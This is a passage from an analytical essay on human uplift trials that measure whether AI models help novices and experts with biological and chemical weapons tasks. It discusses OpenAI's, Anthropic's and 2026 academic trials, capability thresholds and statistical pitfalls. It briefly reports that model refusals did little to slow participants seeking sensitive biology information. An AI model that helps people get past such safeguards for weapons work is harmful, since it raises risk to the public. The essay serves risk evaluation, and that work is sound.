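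Even an unbiased score would measure only access to information. Nobody in the trial did laboratory work, so the score is a surrogate, an easily observed substitute for the outcome that matters. OpenAI's findings suggest that it is a weak one. Participants found detailed protocols online more easily than OpenAI had expected, yet bioterrorism is historically rare. OpenAI inferred that laboratory access and practical expertise are more likely to limit attackers than a lack of information. If so, a model could raise the scores without making an attack much more likely. A model could also help someone fix a failed experiment, a benefit this trial would not have measured.

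Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar point about evaluations in general, and concludes that answering the sceptics probably requires studies of physical work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* uses the term "real uplift" only when AI enables an untrained person to perform a complex technical task competently. By that definition, OpenAI's trial didn't measure real uplift.

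OpenAI and Gryphon based each of the five tasks on a different process and a different biological agent to avoid teaching anyone how to make a weapon. A participant who answered all five perfectly would still not have a plan for making one. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the trial covers every stage without measuring end-to-end task success.

An average over separate tasks can hide a failure that would stop a real project. Someone who scores 10 on four tasks and 2 on the fifth averages 8.4, above OpenAI's level of concern, but in a real process the weak stage might make the other four useless. An average gain of 0.88 points could come from small improvements at stages people already manage or from a large improvement at the one stage where they fail, which would be much more dangerous.

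### A participant's answer and a model's output

OpenAI's rubric lists what a correct answer must contain, and a grader reads each participant's answer and decides whether each item is there. "Scores at least 8 for accuracy" has the form of an output property φ(x,o), where x is the task, but o is the text that the participant handed in, not text that GPT-4 produced. Graders applied the same rubric to the internet-only arms, where there was no model output to check.

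The trial therefore supports two kinds of statement, and neither describes what GPT-4 will write:

| Question | "Access to GPT-4 raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points" | "This answer scores at least 8" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the unit? | A person who attempted five tasks | One participant's written answer |
| What is the baseline? | The internet and prior knowledge, without generative AI | None, since the rubric is the same for everyone |
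| What outcome is recorded? | Accuracy, from 1 to 10 | Whether accuracy reaches the level of concern |
| Over whom or what does the claim range? | The average over vetted US biologists, with one research-only model and five hours | The answer that the graders read |
| What error is allowed? | A 5% chance of a false alarm, spread over all the comparisons, with no target for power | None stated |

Participants' answers depend on how they use the model. Using GPT-4 was optional, and some people who had access ignored it while others relied on it entirely. A biologist might correct a mistake in the model's reply or find a missing step on a website, while a student might copy the mistake or fail to ask the right question. METR (2026) points out that uplift trials measure a model's capability combined with people's ability to use it, so they may underestimate what the model can do with more practised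 users.

Later results from OpenAI suggest how much the two kinds of text can differ. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a follow-up trial with the same five stages. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o or a research-only GPT-4o, and reported how often their answers passed. Righetti compared OpenAI's published figures in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Novices passed 20–30% of the time with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, but a month later OpenAI reported a score of about 0% for GPT-4o alone. Righetti cautioned that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the scoring in between. If the tests were comparable, GPT-4o's own answers almost never passed, even though novices passed more often when they used it.

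## Developers' trials and capability thresholds

Developers run uplift trials mainly to decide what safeguards a new model needs. Many have published policies with capability thresholds, levels of capability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. A threshold is usually written as a sentence, such as "the model can significantly help a novice make a biological weapon", but a trial produces a score or a ratio, so the developer has to judge whether the result shows that the model has crossed the threshold, shows that it has not, or leaves the question open.

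A threshold like this describes what the model could do for some kind of person, which is different from an average effect or an output property. A model might cross it by helping a few novices a great deal, even if the average novice gained little. Nobody could tell from a single output whether a model had crossed it, because help with a long project comes from many answers and from what the person does with them.

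The policy also has to settle what happens when the evidence is unclear. After the 2024 trials by RAND and OpenAI, a difference that was not statistically significant was treated as reassuring. By contrast, according to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards both when a model reached a threshold and when Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under that rule, a small, noisy trial leads to more caution.

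### Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Its ASL-3 threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. The baseline was what those people could achieve with tools available in 2023.

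Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) words the threshold in two ways. A footnote refers to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" weapons, while the main text refers to people trying to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them. Under the footnote's wording, a model that helps with a single stage could cross the threshold, whereas under the main text's wording the help has to extend to the whole project. The difference matters because testers found that Claude Opus 4 helped with some stages and failed at others.

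Anthropic's main human evidence was its two-day trial of planning a biological weapon, which Deloitte graded. The companies SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gives these results, where the score is the share of the grading rubric that a plan achieved:

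| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 | 17 points |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 | 38 points |

Anthropic judged that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. It concluded that Sonnet 4 did not meet the ASL-3 bar, but that the result for Opus 4 was too close to rule ASL-3 out.

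The Opus 4 ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 cut-off, but the groups had only 8 to 10 people each, so the true ratio could easily have been higher. Anthropic does not say whether its ± figures are standard deviations or margins of error. If they are standard deviations, and each group had nine people, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to nearly 4. If they are 95% margins of error, it runs from about 1.5 to about 5. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial could not show that Opus 4 was below the cut-off.

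By the same arithmetic, the verdict on Sonnet 4 is less secure than it looks. The upper end of its interval is about 2.6 on the first reading, just low enough to support the verdict, but 3 or more on the second. The Sonnet 4 group also used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic had other reasons to think Sonnet 4 was well below the threshold, but the trial alone would have been weak evidence for that.

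The upper cut-off had a different problem. The control group averaged 25%, so even a perfect score with Claude would have given a ratio of only 4, below the required 5. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two averages, 0.8 was also impossible, since the largest possible difference was 0.75. If it means a score of 80%, participants using a model could have reached it, at a ratio of 3.2. Anyone who sets a cut-off as a ratio needs to know roughly how the control group will score.

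### When the same ratio means different things

A ratio also treats very different changes as equal. Suppose that access to a model triples the success rate on two invented tasks:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Extra successes in 1,000 attempts | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 20 | About 770 |
| B | 25% | 75% | 50 points | 500 | About 15 |

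The last column gives the trial size needed for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A cut-off of 2.8 misclassifies both tasks, although the model causes 25 times as many additional successes on task B. A trial with ten people in each group would probably record no successes on task A, with or without the model.

An analyst who already has an estimate of the current risk from attacks by novices can multiply it by the ratio of novices' success rates with and without the model to get the new risk, if nothing else changes. Anthropic's trial measured scores, however, and a plan that earns 25% of the points does not have a 25% chance of working. Every participant, with or without Claude, made what Anthropic calls critical failures. If those failures would have stopped every plan, the success rate was zero in all three groups and the ratio of success rates is undefined.

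The ratio of scores also depends on how many easy points the rubric contains. If 20 of 100 points were for steps that everybody got right, removing them would leave the control group with 5 points out of 80 and the Opus 4 group with 43 out of 80. The ratio would rise from about 2.5 to 8.6 even though the plans were the same, while the difference would rise only from 38 to about 48 percentage points. Deloitte revised its rubric between rounds of testing, and under the new version the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53.

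Anthropic acknowledges in the card that it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates come from a probabilistic model. It considered written plans a much weaker proxy than real attempts, but used a similar cut-off to be cautious.

### From the score to the decision

The trial was one of several pieces of evidence, and the results were mixed. Red-teamers from Deloitte thought that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also that it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. The model also attempted two multi-step virology tests alone. Anthropic had decided that it could rule out ASL-3 if the model scored below 50%, and that a score above 80% would count in favor of ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83% on one test and 72% on the other. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat human experts on 17, far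 short of the cut-off of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor.

Anthropic states no formula for combining these results. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, and wrote at the time that it had not determined whether the model required those safeguards. Epoch AI thought the evaluations gave no strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3 anyway. Both judgments can be right, because the test under the policy was whether Anthropic could rule out the danger.

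Four months later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the planning trials as an important update to RAND's null result and attributed the change to better models. Better models probably explain much of the change, but Anthropic had also removed the safeguards, while RAND's teams struggled with refusals. The trials also differed in who took part, how long they had and how experts scored the plans, so comparing the results cannot show how much each difference contributed.

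Anthropic also describes a small laboratory pilot from 2024, in which eight people carried out basic procedures with either Claude or only the internet. It found no evidence of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. Anthropic took the result as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people assume, and co-sponsored a larger laboratory trial to test this.

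### The 2026 thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1, which closely resembles the old ASL-3 threshold, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and deploy known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and a model meets it if it can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

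In the card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Mythos 5 as having passed and applies the safeguards. It adds that once suitable safeguards are in place, it may examine the threshold question in less detail, because less depends on the answer. This is sensible for deciding whether to apply safeguards, but it removes a reason to run a good trial with novices, since the developer no longer needs to know how large the uplift is. Anyone estimating the damage from a failed safeguard would still want to know.

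The evidence from human trials for CB-2 was limited. In one trial, five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, developed attack scenarios with the model. In another, seven chemists worked with the model and three with only the internet. Anthropic reported that the model gave significant uplift compared with using only the internet.

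The strongest sign of CB-2 capability came from an exercise in defending a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to design a strategy with Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better strategies than all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

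The exercise is suggestive, but it did not measure uplift as a trial would, because all six teams had the model. It cannot show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without the model. With only six teams, non-specialists would take the top two places one time in five even if they and the specialists were equally good. The expert graders estimated that the same work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but there was no control group to measure this.

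Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 does not cross CB-2, and called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It also wrote that the model can probably speed up expert teams working on novel weapons and materially increase their chances of success, which is uplift as trials define it. The model stays below CB-2 because the threshold requires it to replace a specialist, and Anthropic found it too weak at generating new ideas and recovering from serious mistakes. A trial could find a large average effect among experts without showing whether the model crosses CB-2. A more direct test would have to compare teams that have the model with teams that have a real specialist.

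Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with filters that block advanced biology, and offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same arrangement for the next version. The capability judgment therefore applies to one underlying model, and the public's access to its capabilities depends on the safeguards around it.

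In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It also decided that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticizes the Mythos 5.1 assessment for depending heavily on evaluations that require human participants and experts.

In a report quoted by WDBO, an American news outlet, Anthropic said that its 2025 models were well below the point where they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that for current models "the evidence is no longer certain".

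The ratios would not have revealed this change. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores in a virology trial of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people with the model. The ratio is about 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, but the tasks were different, so the newer model may still have been more helpful.

### Thresholds about people, evidence about models

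In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed one human uplift trial for Anthropic and none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The count presumably covers only the models that were current at the time, since OpenAI had published a trial in 2024. Meta had run trials with its Llama 3 models that year and reported no significant uplift.

Several of these companies nevertheless define their thresholds in terms of the help a model gives people. OpenAI defines its middle tier of risk this way, and Google DeepMind's framework also refers to uplift for people who want to cause harm. A developer that hasn't run a trial has to infer that help from benchmarks, red-teaming and expert opinion.

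In its test of 33 weapons questions, Anthropic used the model's own answers in place of those of an "uplifted novice". This assumes that a novice with the model would do about as well as the model alone. Righetti's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o results gives reason to doubt that assumption.

The thresholds compare as follows:

| Threshold | Who receives the help | What counts as crossing it | Evidence from people |
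|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help, compared with 2023 tools | A planning trial with 8 to 10 people in each group |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help with known weapons of catastrophic potential | Red-teaming by experts; Anthropic assumes that the model crosses it |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (2026) | Well-resourced teams | Replacing rare specialists in work on novel weapons | Small expert trials and a tabletop exercise |
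| OpenAI, middle tier (2026) | Novices | Meaningful assistance, compared with 2021 tools | No trial in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 list |

### What practitioners say goes wrong

Interviews by Paskov and colleagues help explain why even a developer that runs trials may struggle to interpret them. The researchers approached 53 people and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Only one of those interviewed worked for an AI company, so the interviews mostly describe trials by outsiders. The interviews identify problems but don't measure how much each one distorts a result.

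The model can change during the trial. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches everyone at the same point, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product. If some participants work mostly before the update and others mostly after it, they receive different treatments.

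A developer can prevent this by fixing the version, but the version it tests is usually unfinished. Anthropic ran its Mythos 5 uplift trials on an earlier version without safeguards. It expected the final model to have broadly similar dangerous capabilities but did not compare the two directly.

Baselines also change over time. One interviewee pointed out that studies of AI coding assistants compare them with tools that already completed code automatically. The choice of baseline can affect decisions about the ASL-3 threshold, whose baseline was tools available in 2023, including chatbots. The control group in the planning trial had only basic internet resources, so if 2023 chatbots would have improved its plans, the trial overstated uplift relative to that baseline.

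Control groups may also cheat by using AI. The practitioners suggested using restricted laptops and letting participants admit to AI use after the trial without penalty. Large rewards for success make a trial more realistic, since a real attacker is highly motivated, but they also give the control group more reason to cheat. A two-day trial is easier to supervise than one that lasts months, but it provides less evidence about long projects.

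Skill with AI may matter most for thresholds. One interviewee expected little uplift for a person who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Another distinguished between how much a model helps people today and how much it would help in a few years, once they had learned to use it. A trial measures the first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second, particularly if it publishes the model's weights and cannot withdraw them. Training participants beforehand would narrow the gap. Anthropic's 2026 teams narrowed it by each including an experienced user of language models.

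Trials can also study only a few routes to harm. As one interviewee warned, finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others. Participants also know whether they have access to AI, so their expectations may change how hard they work or how much they trust what they read.

### A significance level of 0.005

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines and proposes the 0.005 cut-off for new causal claims. It recommends that researchers preregister their analysis, decide beforehand how large an effect would matter in practice, and analyze people in the groups to which they were assigned, whether or not they used the AI. It also recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers don't know what size to expect.

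That would require far larger trials than developers run. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 0.005 level takes roughly 170 to 300 people in each group. The comparison of seven chemists with three could not have met the standard. Even if the three chemists without the model had ranked last, a one-sided test based on ranks would have given a p-value of 1/120, or about 0.008, because there are 120 ways to choose three people from ten.

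The planning trial for Opus 4 does better because the effect was so large. If its ± figures are standard deviations or 95% margins of error, the 38-point difference passes the 0.005 test despite the tiny groups. The trial therefore gave strong evidence that Opus 4 improved people's plans, but weak evidence about whether the improvement was above or below 2.8 times, which was the question the decision depended on.

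The Sonnet 4 result shows how the stricter level could mislead. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the model's 17-point gain has a p-value of about 0.009, which passes the conventional test but fails the stricter one. A developer that read this failure as "no uplift" would ignore a probable gain of two-thirds over the control group. The guidelines discourage this reading by recommending that researchers treat p-values as a continuous scale and label evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong. They also recommend reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals.

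Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 guidelines produces better trials. *Principles and Guidelines* acknowledges this, and recommends expert review and pilot studies before anyone uses the framework to inform policy.

### Reporting results under STREAM

Outsiders can judge a developer's decision only if they know how the developer tested the model. One practitioner complained that model cards often leave out whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or made a detailed plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts, sets out what a report should disclose. It covers the quality of the reporting, so a developer could comply fully while describing a poor test.

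STREAM's main checklist applies to benchmarks, in which a model answers questions without human participants. *Principles and Guidelines* says that STREAM excludes randomized trials, although an appendix to STREAM offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies. Many of the checklist's requirements would also suit a trial. Under the checklist, developers must state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, who graded the answers, how far the graders agreed, and how uncertain the scores are. They must also state what evidence would overturn their conclusion and whether they specified that evidence in advance.

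Anthropic's account of the Opus 4 trial meets some of these requirements. It gives both cut-offs, names the grader and reports averages with a ± figure. But it doesn't explain that figure, so readers cannot tell whether the trial excluded a ratio of 2.8 for Sonnet 4. STREAM cites the trial as an example of a test whose value may be limited if outsiders cannot scrutinize its methods.

Developers cannot always publish a weapons trial in full, because some details would help an attacker. In those cases, STREAM recommends that they show the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that body's statement in the report.

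## Two trials reported in 2026, on a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 gave novices far longer to work with AI than the five hours OpenAI had allowed in 2024. Their results seem to conflict. In the computer trial, novices with language models got biology tasks right about three and a half times as often as novices with only the internet. In the laboratory trial, 4 of 77 novices with models completed the main set of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without them.

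### Eight sets of tasks on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The researchers gave tasks from eight benchmarks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Six of the benchmarks consist of questions, for example about what went wrong in a virology experiment, and participants had between 90 minutes and six hours for each one. The other two contain longer design and programming tasks, and participants had 13 hours for the longest.

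Participants with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answer against another's. The other participants could search the web but had to avoid AI-written summaries.

Only part of this study was a randomized trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds to work with or without AI on the long tasks. Another ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, worked through the six sets of questions over two months, switching between AI and internet-only work by a fixed rule. Because each of them worked under both conditions, differences in ability mostly cancel out. But a fixed rule is less reliable than random assignment at preventing one condition from getting easier questions. People also retain biology they learn from a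 model when they later work without one, which would make the measured uplift too small. The results on six of the eight benchmarks depend on only these ten people.

Overall, access to AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, which is not quite right, because odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.5-fold, while the odds rose from about 1:19 to about 1:5. The two ratios are close when most answers are wrong, but they can differ widely otherwise. If half of the unaided answers had been right, the same odds ratio would have raised accuracy to 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

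Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where people have to pick every correct statement from a list, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. On the long virology design task, they scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups received the key scientific paper at the start of that task, which left less for a model to find.

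Zhang and colleagues also compared the novices with experts who had the internet but no AI. Novices with AI scored higher on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, including the Virology Capabilities Test, where the experts scored 22.2%. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on that test. The result suggests that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match a hurried expert, but it doesn't show what an expert could do with a model.

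The models' safeguards seem to have done little to slow the novices, although the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information, but that figure counts people whose comments gave no sign of difficulty, even if they never said they had none. The researchers labeled the comments automatically, and the labels show an AI refusing a request for 22% of internet-only participants, who were not supposed to use AI. Either some labels are wrong or some participants broke the rules.

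### Models alone often beat the people using them

Models working alone often did better than the novices who had access to them:

| Benchmark | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

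The best model outscored the novices on most benchmarks with scores for both. A novice could have nearly doubled their score on the molecular biology questions by copying a model's answers.

The comparison with the best model is a little unfair, because a novice doesn't know in advance which model is best. Novices did about as well as the average model on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. They beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, although a few participants had found some of its questions in full online.

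How people used the models may be part of the explanation. Most participants with AI (83%) tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing one model with another. Those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This makes sense for people who know little biology, because when they overrule a model they will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. When participants with AI were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time.

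A model's own score is therefore an unreliable measure of what a novice can achieve with it. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on weapons questions, it used the model's answers in place of those of a novice using the model. If people behaved as they did in this study, that substitution would overstate what novices could do. In OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o, however, novices using the model passed far more often than the model did alone, which suggests the opposite error. The direction of the error seems to depend on the task and the users.

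### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks carrying out experiments, something none of the computer tasks required. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Massachusetts between June and August 2025.

Participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks: handling small volumes of liquid, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and measuring RNA. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which modelled the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that completing them all would not produce anything dangerous.

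All participants first received safety training and four hours of training in using language models. Then 77 people were randomly assigned to use both the internet and the latest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, without the companies' safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants received no instructions on which protocol to follow or which supplies to choose. The study laptops blocked messaging for everyone and AI for the internet-only group. In an exit survey, only four people in the internet-only group reported occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion.

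Participants knew which group they were in, but the assessors who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected samples under code names, and the assessors received samples from both groups mixed together. Success depended mainly on instrument readings, which left much less room for opinion than grading a written plan.

The researchers publicly registered the trial before it began. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks, and the estimand was the difference between the groups in the proportion of people who did, including those who dropped out. Registration prevented a repeat of the dispute over OpenAI's trial, in which Marcus chose a main outcome after seeing the results. The researchers made two changes before they knew who was in which group. After the trial ended, they lowered the standard for virus production, because participants had received too little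 material to meet the original one. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small counts.

### Four successes against five

In the AI group, 5.2% of people completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A one-sided test for a benefit from AI gave a p-value of 0.76.

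These results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If one more person had succeeded with AI and one fewer without it, the success rate would have been higher with AI. The trial also cannot show whether any of the four people who succeeded with AI would have failed without it.

Hong and colleagues had planned a much more sensitive trial. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Detecting a difference that large with 90% power takes only about 75 people in each group. The actual success rates were very different:

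| Task | Assumed without AI | Actual without AI | Assumed with AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53.0% | 55.3% | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42.0% | 11.8% | 63.0% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Cloning and virus production proved far harder than the researchers had expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. An 80% chance would have required roughly 315 people in each group, about four times as many as took part.

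The trial was more informative about the difference in success rates than about their ratio. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. This excludes both the 22-point gain that the researchers had assumed and the 15-point gain predicted by a panel of subject experts and skilled forecasters, who expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. The panel clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but it may have been right about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances, because its forecast implies a ratio of 2.25 and the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62.

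In a post for METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, trial co-author Luca Righetti wrote that the result had surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and that several people had somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk. A modest reduction seems reasonable for novices using models from mid-2025, mainly because so few people in either group succeeded.

### Cell culture, pooled results and smaller steps

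The clearest sign of uplift came from cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The gap was wider among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%, p = 0.025). However, having AI may affect who keeps attending, so randomization protects this comparison less well against bias.

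Hong and colleagues write in their discussion that access to AI "did improve cell culture performance". This is probably true, but the evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. Cell culture was one of four secondary outcomes, which the researchers tested without correcting for multiple comparisons because each reflects a different skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. The tests were also one-sided, and a two-sided test comparing the success rates of 68.8% and 55.3% would give a p-value of about 0.1.

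Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers decided after seeing the data to also pool the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The model gives each task its own effect but pulls the five estimates toward one another, so the estimate for a task with few successes is partly based on results from tasks with many. It also accounts for differences in participants' skill. The researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval and about an 86% probability that AI provides any benefit.

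The pooled estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, even though the measured ratio was 0.79, because evidence from tasks such as cell culture outweighs evidence from the nine people who completed the whole sequence. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps with different tasks to a similar degree, but that is doubtful here. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often gave them wrong sequences and supplies. Five tasks are also a small sample for estimating the effect on a typical task.

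A finer analysis split four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on every step except the final step of cloning. (Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17 steps in its own summary.) These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who completes a late step has also completed the earlier ones, and the same people attempted all the tasks.

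The count also depends on which steps the researchers include. The 22 steps leave out a pre-registered milestone for virus production, which 13.0% of the AI group and 13.2% of the internet group reached. A better summary uses the furthest step each person reached and gives a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

The eight-week trial was too short to show whether someone without that deadline would be more likely to turn faster progress into a finished product or to get stuck at the same final step as everyone else.

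### What the transcripts add

One of the models in the laboratory trial, o3, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Hong and colleagues offer several reasons why a model with such a score might not help a novice at the bench. Experts write the benchmark questions and include the right technical details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Many people may not have used the models well, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, heavier use did not predict success in cell culture.

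In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND reported more evidence for another explanation, that the models often gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues reconstructed each participant's timeline and analyzed the conversations with the models. They began with a part of the cloning task that needs no laboratory skill: choosing the right DNA fragments from a supplied collection and the right method for joining them.

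In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the correct ones. Only 12 of them completed the cloning task, which suggested that most of the others had failed because they lacked hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. The team therefore checked the laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt, and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong fragments and another four the wrong method.

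Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan in their last attempt that could not have worked, however skilled they were. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did. The success rate for the hands-on work was therefore 41%, instead of 21% under the original coding.

The 41% rate may be too high for people who did not choose correctly, because those who did may also have been better at laboratory work, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat it as an upper estimate. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, twice as many as did. Those 25 would be 32% of the AI group, compared with an 18% success rate in the internet group.

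Rodriguez and colleagues also report that the mid-2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models do not make, and that the older models handled poorly written prompts much worse. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find greater uplift, which is a good reason not to treat the 2025 result as reassurance about current models.

Scoring the advice is the part of these trials closest to checking an output property. Because the cloning task has a known answer, a grader can judge whether a single model reply recommends the right fragments, regardless of what the user did next. The grader is checking a condition φ(x,o), where x is the conversation so far and o is the reply. Researchers can also ask a new model the same question without recruiting anyone.

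A participant who gets correct advice can still fail by ignoring it or spoiling the experiment, and one who gets bad advice from a model can still find the right answer on a website. The recoded figures describe only the AI group, so they can't show whether people with AI chose fragments better or worse than people without it. Under the original, more lenient coding, the AI group made its first requests sooner, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Measuring how much the success rate rises with better advice would require a new trial with new models.

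### Novices or experts

Both trials recruited novices, but researchers disagree about how much we can infer about the overall risk from novices' results. Zhang and colleagues think models are lowering one of the main barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialized expertise, so a growing number of people could attempt misuse. On this view, novices matter because there are so many of them.

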